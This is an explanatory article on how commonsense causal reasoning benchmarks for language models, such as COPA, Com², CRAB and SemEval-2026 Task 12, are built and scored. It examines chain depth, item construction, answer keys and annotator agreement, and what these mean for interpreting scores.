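# Evaluating complex commonsense causal reasoning in large language models: how benchmark design affects what a score means

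## What commonsense causal tests ask

Commonsense causal reasoning means judging the causes and effects of everyday events from general knowledge, without data or formulas. For example, people expect a wet floor when they hear that a neighbour left the bath running, and they can suggest causes for a wet floor, such as an overflowing bath, a leaking pipe or a dog. Researchers have long wanted computers to reason this way, and they have had a widely used test for it since 2011. The systems tested today are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

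A commonsense causal test, or benchmark, is a fixed set of questions with an answer key listing the option or options its makers count as right. A program compares the model's choices with the key and reports a percentage. Whether that percentage measures how much causal reasoning the model can do depends on the makers' design decisions: what chain of events each question is based on, who decides the right answer, how the wrong options are produced and how the program gives credit.

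### A COPA item

Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Adrian Bejan and Andrew Gordon published Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), a test with very short items, in 2011. A year later it was a task at SemEval, a recurring workshop where research teams run their systems on the same data. *SemEval-2012 Task 7* (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012) illustrates the format with a man who loses his balance on a ladder. The question is what happened as a result, and the two choices are that he fell off the ladder or that he climbed up it.

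Every COPA item has a one-sentence premise about an event, a question, and two options. The question is about either the event's effect (a forwards item) or its cause (a backwards item). One option is right, and the other is a distractor, a wrong option written to look plausible. In a backwards item from the same paper, a man has fallen unconscious, and the options are that an assailant struck him on the head or that an assailant took his wallet.

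The wallet shows what a distractor is for. Robbery and unconsciousness belong to the same kind of scene, but losing a wallet does not knock anyone out. Roemmele and Gordon (2024), in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, call this the hardest part of an item to write: the wrong option should relate to the premise in meaning or in time and yet have no obvious causal tie to it. Gordon, in *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, the test's web page, gives a milder case. A man has broken his toe, and the cause is either a hole in his sock or a hammer he dropped on his foot. Socks and toes probably keep company in print more often than hammers and toes do, so a program that merely counted which words appear together might well choose the sock. (COPA's authors did not fully succeed in this, since other researchers later found telltale wording in the options.)

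The benchmark has 1,000 items, 500 for developing a system and 500 for testing it. The position of the right option is random, so blind guessing earns 50% on average. A model that could reliably answer half the items and guessed on the rest would score about 75%, which overstates the share it could reliably answer.

People find the items easy. Gordon and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.965 between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They replaced all 26 items on which raters disagreed.

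### Plausible, seldom certain

The premise does not prove that the man on the ladder fell. He may have grabbed the gutter, or even steadied himself and climbed on, as in the wrong option. Gordon and colleagues state that both alternatives are conceivable and that neither follows logically from the premise. The item requires a defeasible inference, one that is reasonable on present information but that further information could overturn.

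Nearly all everyday causal claims are uncertain. *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* (Cui, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, traces this uncertainty to two sources. One is missing facts. "Rain makes roads slippery" omits how hard it rained and whether the road is asphalt, gravel or cobblestone. The other is that the causal link may hold only some of the time, or may be a mistake. Smoking leads to lung cancer, yet some heavy smokers never develop it. Both sources affect the claim that someone slipped because of a banana peel, since the peel may be fresh or dried, and the actual cause may be a wet or oily floor underneath. The survey contrasts such "empirical" causality with "first-principle" causality, which rests on established laws such as the one connecting mass and gravity.

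The answer key of a commonsense test therefore records which option is more plausible than the others. Falling off the ladder is right because it is more plausible than climbing up the ladder. If "he grabbed the gutter" replaced the climbing option, the premise and the right answer would stay the same, but the right answer would be much harder to identify. So the options are part of the question, unlike in arithmetic, where a sum has the same answer whatever options are offered.

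In formal causal inference, by contrast, the question supplies probabilities and a set of causal relations, and the answer follows by calculation. *CLadder* (2023) tests this kind of reasoning with questions that each describe a self-contained hypothetical world and have a ground-truth answer reached through a series of correct steps. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, limiting its study to causal knowledge in textual form and leaving the numerical kind to statistics. A model could do well at one kind of reasoning and badly at the other, because calculating conditional probabilities doesn't require everyday knowledge, such as that hammers break toes, and that knowledge doesn't help with the calculation.

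### Chains, graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

The commonsense tests have nevertheless borrowed much of their vocabulary from the formal side. Suppose a woman forgets to plug in her phone at night. The battery goes flat, the alarm does not ring, she oversleeps, and she misses her train. This is a causal chain, a sequence of events in which each is said to cause the next. It has five events and four causal steps.

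Now suppose that she sometimes stays out late, and that a late night makes her more likely to forget the charger and also more likely to oversleep whether or not the alarm rings. The late night has two arrows leading out of it, and oversleeping has two leading in. The drawing is now a causal event graph, which *Com2* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) defines as a set of events in ordinary language joined by arrows, each running from a cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop, so no event can be among its own causes.

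The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question about such a graph, concerning association, intervention and counterfactuals. He and Dana Mackenzie explain them for general readers in *The Book of Why* (2018). Association concerns which things tend to occur together. Suppose that one night in five is a late night, and that the phone is flat after 40% of late nights and 10% of other nights. When the phone is flat, she misses the train 80% of the time after a late night and 40% of the time otherwise. On average, 100 mornings will include 8 flat phones after late nights and 8 after other nights. Because these groups are the same size, someone who sees a flat phone should put the chance of a missed train at 60%, the average of 80% and 40%.

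An intervention is an outside action or event that breaks the usual course of things. Suppose a prankster drains the battery every night, regardless of how she spent the evening. Over 100 mornings she now misses the train on 16 of the 20 that follow late nights and on 32 of the other 80. That makes 48%. In Pearl's notation:

P(missed | flat) = 0.60, but P(missed | do(flat)) = 0.48.

The gap exists because a flat phone is normally a sign that the woman had a late night, but not when somebody else has drained it. The "do" represents this second case by removing the usual causal arrow from her evening to her battery.

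A counterfactual concerns what would have happened if a past event had been different. For example, a woman's phone was flat yesterday morning and she missed her train. Would she have caught it if she had charged the phone? Averages over many mornings do not settle this, because the answer depends on everything else that was true of that particular morning. If she had come home at 4 a.m., she might have slept through the alarm even with a charged phone.

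A commonsense test uses these ideas without the numbers. In Com², a benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, an intervention is typically an extra event in the question that breaks the familiar chain, such as a flatmate banging on the door at seven. The usual ending no longer follows, so the model has to pick another from a short list.

The borrowed labels do not always fit well. The Com² paper puts one sample question, what would eventually have happened if a woman named Sarah had ignored her symptoms, in the category for plain long-term outcomes. It puts another, what happens next if a coin floats away in zero gravity, in the counterfactual category. By Pearl's definition, the question about Sarah seems to fit the word "counterfactual" better. A score for "counterfactual reasoning" is therefore first of all a score on the items the benchmark's makers put in that category.

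### Depth, breadth and construct validity

Harder questions are supposed to demand depth and breadth. Depth is the number of causal steps a model must follow to reach the answer. The chain from the forgotten charger to the missed train has a depth of four. COPA items generally have a depth of about one, as in the step from losing one's balance to falling off a ladder. Breadth is the range of alternative courses of events, including unlikely ones, that a model must weigh. For example, the flatmate might knock, the train might run late, or the phone might have enough charge left. A question can have a long causal chain but few alternatives to weigh, or the reverse.

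The number of causal steps in a story depends on how finely the writer divides the events. If a flat phone means that an alarm doesn't ring and someone misses a train, the writer could include the alarm as a step or link the phone directly to the missed train. A model may also need fewer steps than the writer intended. Stories about flat phones and missed trains are common enough that it could connect the two from memory without considering the alarm. The number of steps behind a question therefore gives only an upper estimate of how much reasoning a model did to answer it, and that estimate is sometimes poor.

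This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. WGU Labs' *Test-Taking Savvy Isn't Knowledge* describes how students can guess answers to multiple-choice questions from the wording of the question or from the set of options. If students can find the right answer far more often than chance without seeing the question, something in the options must be giving it away, and their marks reflect test-taking skill as well as knowledge of the subject. A model's score has the same problem if the model picks the right cause of the broken toe for a reason unrelated to causes.

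Gordon and colleagues designed COPA around questions that a machine could grade and that could still serve as a proxy for "the complex, generative imagination of readers". They did not claim that choosing between two sentences was the whole of causal reasoning. A human reader who hears about the man on the ladder also wonders how high up he was, what he was doing there and whether he had been drinking. The quality of the proxy mattered little while programs were doing badly, because nobody was likely to credit a program with this harder reasoning when it was failing the easier task.

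### Why the tests became "complex"

By 2024, some models answered COPA almost perfectly, according to Roemmele and Gordon. They described this as the normal life cycle of a benchmark, in which researchers replace each test with a harder one once systems master it. When scores are near the ceiling, a test no longer separates good models from better ones. Near-perfect scores are also harder to interpret because COPA's questions are freely available online, and Roemmele and Gordon acknowledge that models may have seen them in training.

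Researchers agreed that harder tests were needed, but they had different ideas of what "harder" meant. Xiong and colleagues objected that one-step questions are easy for anyone who has the relevant knowledge. People often want to know about long-term effects and unusual circumstances, and the paper gives the example of playing basketball with a calcium deficiency. Com² therefore includes questions about the final effects in a causal chain, sudden events that change its course, and ways to prevent a bad outcome. A separate and supposedly harder part uses detective stories, which contain many interwoven clues.

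Chi and colleagues worried more about models answering from memory. They distinguish "level-1" reasoning, in which a model retrieves causal knowledge it already holds or finds in the passage it is given, from "level-2" reasoning, in which it can work out new causal knowledge. Their test, CausalProbe-2024, therefore draws on news articles published after the training cutoffs of the models they studied. They restrict it to a single cause and a single effect, with no intermediate events, so its causal chains are no longer than COPA's.

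*SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose difficulty lies in the evidence. The task is called Abductive Event Reasoning (AER), after abduction, the search for the best explanation of an observation. A model receives news reports on a topic, nearly 20 on average and some deliberately irrelevant, and must choose the direct cause or causes of an event. For a flood, the direct cause would be prolonged heavy rain rather than background climate warming. The task can be very hard for a model even when there is no long causal chain to follow.

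"Complex" may therefore refer to how long a causal chain is, how strange its course is, how novel its subject is or how much the model has to read. Only Com² among these tests sets out to vary depth and breadth, and a low score on one of the others may have little to do with either. The table compares the four tests. A multi-select question, in the third column, has one or more correct options, and the model should choose all of them. A difficulty tier is a part of a test that its makers label as easier or harder than another part.

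| Test and date | Source of the items | Answer format | Size and difficulty tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (2011) | Human authors writing about everyday events | Two options, one right | 1,000 items; no tiers |
| CausalProbe-2024 (2024) | Language models writing from BBC and Guardian articles of January to April 2024 | One right option in Easy and Hard; one to four right options in Multiple-choice | Easy and Hard, 3,461 items each, plus the Multiple-choice set |
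| Com² (June 2025) | A language model writing from causal chains (main) and detective stories (hard) | One right option in most tasks; multi-select for questions about prevention | 3,754 items: 2,500 main and 1,254 hard |
| SemEval-2026 Task 12, AER (March 2026) | News reports of 2016 to 2025, processed by language models and checked by people | Four options, one or more right | 2,831 items; no tiers |

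## Building questions from chains of events

Xiong and colleagues published the prompts for every stage of Com², so a reader can follow an item from an event to a finished question. The researchers wrote very little of the test themselves. They used gpt-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, to generate the events, chains, questions, options and answers.

### From seed events to finished questions

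Xiong and colleagues started with a few events from CauseNet, a large graph of causal claims that other researchers had extracted from web text. They showed these events to gpt-4o-mini as examples and asked for as many new ones as possible, in areas such as health, sport, economics and art. Some of the new events are concrete, meaning they really happened, and the others are abstract, with no particular time or place. Only the counterfactual questions start from concrete events.

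Each event then becomes the start of a chain. The researchers asked for five events and four causal links, for a course of events that is common in real life, and for a "proper time gap", so that nobody could infer the last event from the first alone. Next, gpt-4o-mini wrote further chains to go with the first one, and together they make up the causal event graph. The kind of chain it added determines the question type. Finally, it turned each graph into a question with options, an answer and a worked solution in the first person. (For three of the five types the solution has to include a deliberate mistake and then correct it.)

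| Question type | Chains behind it | What the question gives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | One common chain | The first event | The last event |
| Decision | Two chains with bad endings, one likely and one much less so | The first event and the danger | Every option that would break a chain at one of its middle events |
| Transition | One sound chain and two that fail as a whole | The first event | The last event of the sound chain |
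| Intervention | A likely chain and a less likely one | The first event, plus an event that interrupts the likely chain | The last event of the less likely chain |
| Counterfactual | An ordinary chain and one that starts from an altered first event | The altered first event | The last event of the altered chain |

One decision item is about how to prevent a disaster during a hot-air balloon trip. The correct options are checking the equipment, training pilots for extreme conditions and setting up no-fly zones in crowded airspace. Each would presumably stop an event in the middle of the chain, such as a burner failing in flight, before it led to a crash.

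The instructions for the intervention type contradict each other. Xiong and colleagues say the ending of the interrupted chain serves as a wrong option, which makes sense because a model that overlooks the interruption should choose it. But their prompt for writing the two chains requires both to end in the same event. The interruption would then not change the outcome, and a model could overlook it and still answer correctly. At least one item in the paper avoids this problem: someone who has watched a meteor shower decides to organise a gathering for the next one, but develops a sudden interest in astronomy instead. The right answer is enrolling in an astrophysics course, and one wrong option is deeper friendships, the natural result of the gathering. Xiong and colleagues don't report how many of the 500 intervention items have two different endings.

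Other sample questions make little use of the causal graphs they were built from. In the sample transition item, the model has to identify the first step in building a bookshelf. The answer is to gather materials and tools, which can be worked out without a causal chain. In the sample intervention item, a child snaps a twig, a nearby animal hears it and perceives danger, and the question is what happens next. The answer, that the animal hides in a burrow, takes one causal step, although the chain behind the question should have four. Xiong and colleagues list as a limitation that the causal graphs could have guided the writing more closely and step by step.

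### Why the middle events stay out of the question

All five question prompts require the question to leave out the middle events of the chain, which is supposed to make the model work through them. In one chain, a woman forgets to plug in her phone and ends up missing her train. If the question also mentioned that her alarm did not ring, a model could start from there and would have only two of the four links left to work through.

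The drawback is that the first event doesn't show which chain the writer had in mind. A forgotten charger may lead to a missed train, but it may also lead to a missed call from a child's school or to the purchase of a second charger. The "time gap" makes this worse, because Xiong and colleagues wanted an ending that nobody could infer from the first event, and then a question about the most plausible ending given that event. Such a question has an answer only because the options limit the possible endings to a handful. But with the options in view, a model can answer without building the chain, by comparing each option directly with the first event and choosing the best match.

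### Sound links, unsound chains

A chain may fail as a whole even if each link is sound on its own. *ReCo* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by several of the Com² researchers, describes two ways this happens.

In a threshold effect, the first event causes the second, but too weakly for the second to cause the third. For example, people who swim in the sea swallow salt water, and swallowing salt water causes dehydration, but a swimmer swallows only tens of millilitres and it takes hundreds to cause dehydration. In scene drift, the two links belong to different situations. Playing games can lead to a dispute, and a dispute can lead to a red card, but these links are connected only by the word "dispute", which refers first to two people arguing over a video game and then to a footballer arguing with a referee.

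Both failures are common when a program joins causal pairs by matching their wording. For the 2022 paper, annotators examined 1,400 five-event chains from CauseNet and 2,911 from a Chinese graph based on news reports, and marked the first link at which each chain broke. Judging by the sizes of the resulting data sets, 1,102 of the English chains (79%) were still sound after two links and 797 (57%) after three, compared with 72% and 48% of the Chinese chains. A language model that writes a whole chain in one go probably does better, because its context includes the earlier events.

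For its transition questions, Com² uses gpt-4o-mini to generate one sound chain and two deliberately broken ones, one with scene drift and one with a threshold effect. The ending of a broken chain then serves as a wrong option. This is risky because a broken chain can still end in a true conclusion. For example, someone who spends a whole day swimming in the sea may well become dehydrated from the sun and the exercise.

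### The probability of a whole chain

Chains also weaken with length when nothing is wrong with them. Suppose that each of the four links between the forgotten charger and the missed train holds with probability 0.8. Then:

P(whole chain | forgotten charger) = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

Each link is likely to hold, but the full chain is more likely than not to break somewhere. Each link would need a probability of about 0.84 for the full chain to have an even chance of holding.

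This calculation is correct only if 0.8 is the probability of the next event given all the earlier events in the chain, not just the one immediately before. Swallowing salt water might cause dehydration in 80% of all recorded cases but in almost none of the cases that involve a swimmer. Multiplying the general figures would then give far too high a result for the swimmer, which is the threshold effect again, expressed in numbers.

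The 0.41 is also the probability that the whole chain happens, which is lower than the probability that its last event happens. The woman could miss her train without oversleeping, for example because of a burst pipe. Suppose each event still has a 10% chance of happening when the one before it has not. The probability then falls over the four links from 0.80 to 0.66, 0.56 and 0.49, so she misses the train on about half of such mornings.

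Leaving burst pipes aside, whether the missed train is the most likely outcome depends on what happens on the other 59% of mornings. The chain breaks at the first link 20% of the time, at the second 16%, at the third 13% and at the fourth 10%. If she catches her usual train in all of these cases, catching it is the most likely outcome, at 59%. If each break leads to a different ending, the missed train is the most likely outcome, at 41%, because no other ending has more than a 20% chance.

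Everyday chains are often of the first kind. I would guess this is especially true of chains that describe a mishap, because a mishap can fail to happen at many points, and the result is then an ordinary day.

Xiong and colleagues treat the most likely outcome as the correct answer, but nobody measured how likely the outcomes in Com² are, and the options might not include the uneventful ending. An answer taken from the end of a chain can therefore be wrong even when every link in the chain is correct.

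### Chains from people's own descriptions

Test makers can avoid most scene drift by taking all the events from a single activity. For *COLD*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2024) used a collection of crowd workers' step-by-step descriptions of 40 daily activities, with 100 descriptions of each. They chose five activities: baking a cake, riding a bus, shopping for groceries, taking a train and planting a tree.

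Such descriptions record the order of events, which is not the same as their causes. An air passenger boards the plane before waiting at the luggage belt, but boarding does not cause the wait, since a passenger with only hand luggage walks straight past the belt. Checking in a suitcase does cause it. Joshi and colleagues express the strength of a causal link as a difference between two interventions:

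P(wait | do(check in a suitcase)) − P(wait | do(not check in a suitcase)).

The researchers drew a causal graph for each activity by hand. A program then searched each graph for sets of three events in which no open path of arrows connects one event to the other two. That event becomes the wrong option. In one item, the premise is turning off the oven, and the possible causes are heating the oven and going to the store for ingredients.

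Heating the oven is the right answer, though many people would call it a precondition of turning the oven off rather than its cause. The suitcase formula treats the two alike, because removing a precondition also removes the event. So a COLD score partly reflects knowledge of preconditions.

The graphs yield 4,392 sets of three events. Joshi and colleagues turned these into about 9.5 million questions by swapping in different workers' wordings of the same event. This makes it hard for a model to succeed by memorising sentences, but there are still only 4,392 distinct causal questions, all from five activities. Five graduate students averaged 92.2% on a sample of 100 questions. Among ten small open models of the time, Microsoft's phi-2 did best on every activity, scoring from 72% on the bus ride to 85% on the cake. The models' scores dropped considerably in a version where the wrong option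 could fit the order of events without fitting their causes, which suggests that the models had relied partly on order.

### What a depth curve requires

Plotting accuracy against depth shows how a model's performance changes as the chain gets longer. Com² can't be used for this because all its chains have five events. Comparing its question types wouldn't isolate the effect of depth, since they also differ in wording, number of chains and answer format. The real depth of the items does vary, as the twig and bookshelf examples show, but the items aren't labeled by depth.

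A better design would keep the ending fixed and move the starting point. Suppose the question is always "What is the most likely result?" and the same four options always include missing the train. The first version begins with a woman who oversleeps, one link from the ending. The others begin with an alarm that does not ring (two links), a phone that goes flat overnight (three) and a forgotten charger (four). The topic, wording, options and right answer stay the same, and only the length of the chain changes. A few hundred chains treated this way would give a four-point curve of accuracy against chain length.

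Even this curve would need to be compared with people's scores. At 0.8 per link, support for the right answer falls from 0.80 to 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41 as the chain grows from one link to four, so a model might score worse on long chains because the answer is more doubtful. If people answer the same versions, benchmark makers can see how much of the decline is peculiar to the model. A flat curve would also be ambiguous, because a model may skip links by answering from memory.

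*ACCORD* (Roewer-Després, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is an early framework for varying the number of commonsense steps in a question beyond the usual one or two. It uses counterfactual questions to separate reasoning from stored knowledge. The leading models of that time scored below chance when the number of steps increased only moderately.

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, controlled length more strictly by removing common sense. Their prompts consist of if-then rules about random, meaningless labels. The chains double in length from 1 link to 128, while the wording and the three options (True, False, Indeterminate) stay the same. Most of the 16 open models stayed close to 100% even at 128 links. However, the right answer in this part of the test is always True, so a model that always answered True would have scored 100% at every length. Mixing in chains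 with a missing link would have exposed such a model. The rules also hold without exception, so the result doesn't show how models handle links that hold only most of the time.

The curve is hard to interpret when something else changes along with length. In *CRiT-QA* (2026), GPT-4o's F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missing and superfluous answers, fell from 52.8 on two-step questions to 47.9 on three-step and 36.5 on four-step ones. But the number of misleading chains also rises, from two per two-step question to four per four-step question. *CRiT-QA* adds the extra chains to raise the difficulty, so these figures don't show how much of the fall is due to length.

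Researchers can also adjust for difficulty statistically. *DERELAB* (2026), which tests reasoning that new information can overturn, does so in its analysis. After this adjustment, confidence in the right answer fell with each further step in five of the nine models, by up to 6 or 7 percentage points. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 showed no significant effect. Depth evidently remains a problem for some models but not others, so one model's curve is poor evidence about another's.

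Publishing the whole curve is also worthwhile, because the slope alone can mislead. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) gives average losses of 3.5 points per step on a data set in natural language and 3.0 on one without the usual word cues. On the second data set, two of the models had dropped to guessing by the third or fourth step and had little left to lose, which flattened the line and made the average loss look slightly better.

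### Forks and colliders

Even short graphs can be complex. A fork is one cause with two or more effects, like the late night that leads to both a forgotten charger and oversleeping. A collider is one effect with two or more causes, like the oversleeping in the same example. Two studies compared such structures with plain chains and reached rather different conclusions.

*CRAB* (Romanou, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) uses 384 events from articles on 20 news stories, including Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. For each of 2,730 pairs of events, at least seven crowd workers rated how strongly one event caused the other on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged the ratings and sorted them into four grades, from no causality to high causality. The workers often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like the kappa reported for COPA, was 0.28, and three experts then reviewed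 about a quarter of the pairs. The researchers also sorted groups of events into 774 chains, 924 forks and 115 colliders and compared the models' F1 scores on each type.

| Model | Chains | Forks | Colliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-Alpaca | 49.4 | 38.1 | 29.3 |
| GPT-3 | 40.2 | 38.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 | 38.2 | 44.9 | 25.1 |

All three models did worse on colliders than on linear chains, but GPT-4 did better on forks than on chains. Romanou and colleagues' conclusion that models do worse on complex structures than on chains therefore does not hold in every case. GPT-4 got every pair right in 20.9% of the forks, 5.8% of the chains and 5.4% of the colliders, so by this stricter count chains were about as hard for it as colliders.

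In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) chose each chain of events first, then had a language model write a story to match. They produced about 2,500 stories from invented chains of 4 to 20 events, and more from CauseNet chains of 3 to 9 events. The stories state every link outright, and the test question is whether one event caused another, directly or indirectly. In samples from each set, two graduate students independently rebuilt the exact chain for 97% to 98% of the stories, so the answers are in the text.

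GPT-4o was nearly perfect when the story gave causes before effects. When the story began with the final effect and worked backwards, accuracy fell sharply, and it fell further as the stories grew longer. Length reduced accuracy much less in stories told forwards.

Conflict with stored knowledge had a similar effect. In one story, a stressful job makes a woman lose sleep, and losing sleep makes her happier. Within the story, the job therefore leads to happiness, contrary to what we would expect. When the researchers used a model to write stories from CauseNet chains, GPT-4o scored 99.8% on pairs that fitted its stored knowledge and 67.2% on pairs that conflicted with it. With sentences taken from real web pages, it scored 90.9% and 52.1%, the latter barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the two scores on conflicting pairs only to 73.1%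 and 57.6%.

Accuracy improved far more when Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-4o only to write out the story's causal graph and used a program to read the answer off it. On the conflicting pairs, accuracy rose to 98.7% and 93.2%. This method also improved accuracy on stories told backwards, but that gain disappeared when GPT-4o was given both its graph and the story and had to answer the question itself. Yamin and colleagues conjecture that building the graph forces the model to process the whole story, while a direct question lets it rely on a shortcut.

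Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation. For the CauseNet stories, the graph prompt asks for a single chain containing all the listed events, so the model is told that every event is connected to every other and has to find only their order. A yes-or-no question does not include this information, and the conflicting pairs are difficult precisely because the model has to accept that a connection exists. The weakness may also be temporary, since GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers, closed the gap between forward and backward stories.

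GPT-4o did somewhat worse on stories with forks and colliders than on plain chains, but backward order and conflicting knowledge lowered its performance much more. In a typical story of this kind, heavy rain causes both a power cut and flooded streets, which together cause a traffic jam. Asking only for the graph did not noticeably help on these stories.

The studies disagree about structure largely because CRAB's chains and colliders differ in more than their shape. Its structures come from the averaged ratings of people who often disagreed, and 2,370 of its 2,730 pairs join events from different articles, so often no text states the link. The model must also choose the correct grade from four, whereas Yamin and colleagues required only a yes or a no. CRAB has only 115 colliders, and they may have come from stories with vaguer reporting or less agreement among the raters. The small gap Yamin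 and colleagues found is better evidence about the effect of shape itself. But it comes from stories that state every link, whereas a Com² question requires the model to supply the links.

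## Deciding which answer counts as right

When a question leaves out the links between events, its text alone doesn't determine which ending is right, so benchmark designers need another way to choose the correct answer. They can take it from the chain of events behind the question. They can also show several people all the options and keep the one most of them pick, or ask people to rate each option separately and keep the one with the highest average rating.

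These methods can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the question about the forgotten phone charger offers two endings, missing the train and catching it as usual. The writer of the chain had the missed train in mind. People who see both options may vote for it too, because the mention of a forgotten charger seems to hint at trouble. But if separate groups each rate only one ending, catching the train could easily get the higher rating, since that is what happens on most mornings.

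For Com², Xiong and colleagues used the first method and called the most likely outcome in the causal graph the "assumed truth". In most question types, this is the last event in a chain that gpt-4o-mini wrote. For the detective stories, the same model read each story and named the criminal.

### Picking an option and rating an option

In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) compared the other two methods on existing tests. They drew 125 questions from Social IQa, which is about social situations, and 125 from CommonsenseQA, which covers general knowledge. The Social IQa answer key came from a majority vote of five annotators. In CommonsenseQA, a second annotator had approved each answer.

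The researchers collected five ratings of every option on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Nobody rated more than one option of the same question. Separately, at least five people saw each full question and picked the best answer. If no option led by two votes, five more people picked. The table gives the results, with agreement as Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). A question is "flagged" if its highest-rated option was not the answer in the key.

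| Measure | Social IQa | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Options per question | 3 | 5 |
| Alpha when people pick the best option | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Alpha when people rate single options | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Flagged questions | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| People's choice matches the key: flagged questions | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| People's choice matches the key: other questions | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4 matches the key: flagged questions | 53.8% | 59.3% |
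| GPT-4 matches the key: other questions | 89.9% | 92.0% |

The 22.4% of questions flagged by the ratings (28 in each test) should not all be counted as having wrong answers in the key. When people saw all the options together, the majority choice still matched the key on about 70% of the flagged questions and more than 87% of all questions. Majority vote therefore casts doubt on roughly one answer in eight, compared with more than one in five for ratings.

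Some of the difference is due to chance, because each option had only five ratings. One flagged question is about how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and doing well. "Proud" averaged 4.8 and "relieved" 4.2, but "proud" was not the answer in the key. One rater gave "relieved" a 2, and if that rater had given it a 5, the two options would have tied. Different people rated the two options, so a strict rater for one and a lenient rater for the other can also reverse the order.

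Many of the flagged questions do have faults, however. Palta and colleagues inspected all of them by hand and mostly found ambiguous wording or options that did not fit the question. One CommonsenseQA item asks what a person would need to do if the captain died at sea, and the options include crossing a street, having a party and "man crew". The researchers also inspected an equal number of unflagged questions and found no prominent fault in the vast majority.

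Another weakness of ratings is that people change them easily. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write short arguments for and against the options of 100 questions from the same two tests. The arguments were meant only to point out circumstances that would make an option more or less likely, not to add evidence. For instance, a dropped glass might bounce if it lands on a trampoline. New raters then saw each option with an argument.

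On Social IQa, showing raters an argument against the keyed answer lowered its average rating from 4.11 to 2.72. An argument for a wrong option raised that option's rating from 2.34 to 2.81, slightly above the keyed answer's 2.72. In the same comparison on CommonsenseQA, the keyed answer stayed ahead, 3.28 to 2.86. Arguments for the keyed answer lowered its rating a little on both tests, perhaps because people are suspicious of arguments for the obvious. Benchmark makers who want independent opinions should therefore collect them before raters see any explanation, especially one written by the model that wrote the question.

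### What an alpha of 0.51 means

The answer key for AER, the SemEval-2026 task about the causes of news events, comes from a majority vote. Three annotators independently labeled each pair of events as having no causal relation, a moderate one or a strong one. A moderate relation is direct, but the evidence for it is limited or other causes compete with it. Cao and colleagues discarded a pair if all three annotators chose different labels, and they report an alpha of 0.51.

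Alpha compares the disagreement among annotators with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

If the three labels were equally common, two annotators who labelled at random would disagree two-thirds of the time. An alpha of 0.51 would then mean that they actually disagreed about 33% of the time (0.49 × 0.67). If instead 80% of the labels were "no causal relation" and the other two labels had 10% each, chance disagreement would be only 34%, and the same alpha would mean about 17% actual disagreement. (Alpha can also treat the step from moderate to strong as a smaller disagreement than the step from none to strong, which changes the sums again.)

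Social scientists often want an alpha of at least 0.8 and accept values down to about 0.67 for tentative conclusions, so 0.51 is low by their standard. A model could still score well above 51% on AER, because alpha measures how well individual annotators agree, whereas the answer key records their majority choice, which is usually more reliable than any one annotator's.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that every pair has a true label, and that each annotator independently picks it 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two wrong labels at random. Any two annotators then agree on 66% of pairs, and if the labels are equally common, alpha is about 0.49. All three choose different labels on about 5% of pairs, which the researchers discard. The majority is right on 94% of the remaining pairs, so a perfect judge would score 94% against the majority labels, while a fourth annotator as good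 as the first three would score 76%.

The real ceiling may be higher or lower. Annotators who share a misconception will outvote anyone who doesn't, and the key will contain their mistake. Some pairs may also have no true label because the cause is borderline. A yes-or-no key also needs a cut-off among the three grades. Cao and colleagues built the questions from "strictly verified" pairs, but they don't explain whether a moderate cause counts as a yes.

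The winning team in the competition scored 0.95, so low agreement among annotators evidently did not keep scores low. That doesn't prove that 95% of the key is right, because the teams had 1,819 training questions with answers, and a system trained on them can learn the annotators' habits, including any bad ones. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), on judging how similar stories are, describes a comparable result. Two teams had people label some of the items again and found agreement alphas of only 0.31 and 0.32. One team, which re-labelled 39 items, reported that language models agreed with the official key more than its own annotators did. A model can therefore predict a key better than a person does without being better at the underlying judgement.

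### Whose common sense

A majority vote also depends on who votes. The participants in Palta and colleagues' 2024 study all lived in the United States and had at least an undergraduate degree, and the researchers acknowledge that their results reflect an American view. Answers to causal questions can also depend on where people live. Missing a train makes people late for work in a town with one train an hour, but it hardly matters in a city with one every four minutes, so people there might reasonably choose a different option. Palta and colleagues point to a test of such differences by Acquaye, An and Rudinger, who used plausibility ratings to build questions about common sense in Ghana and the United States.

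People recruited in the same way can also differ a good deal. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used judgements of 4,407 statements by 2,046 online workers, who said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most others would. Of the 21 workers who judged "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed. An answer key based on the majority would mark the other nine as lacking common sense.

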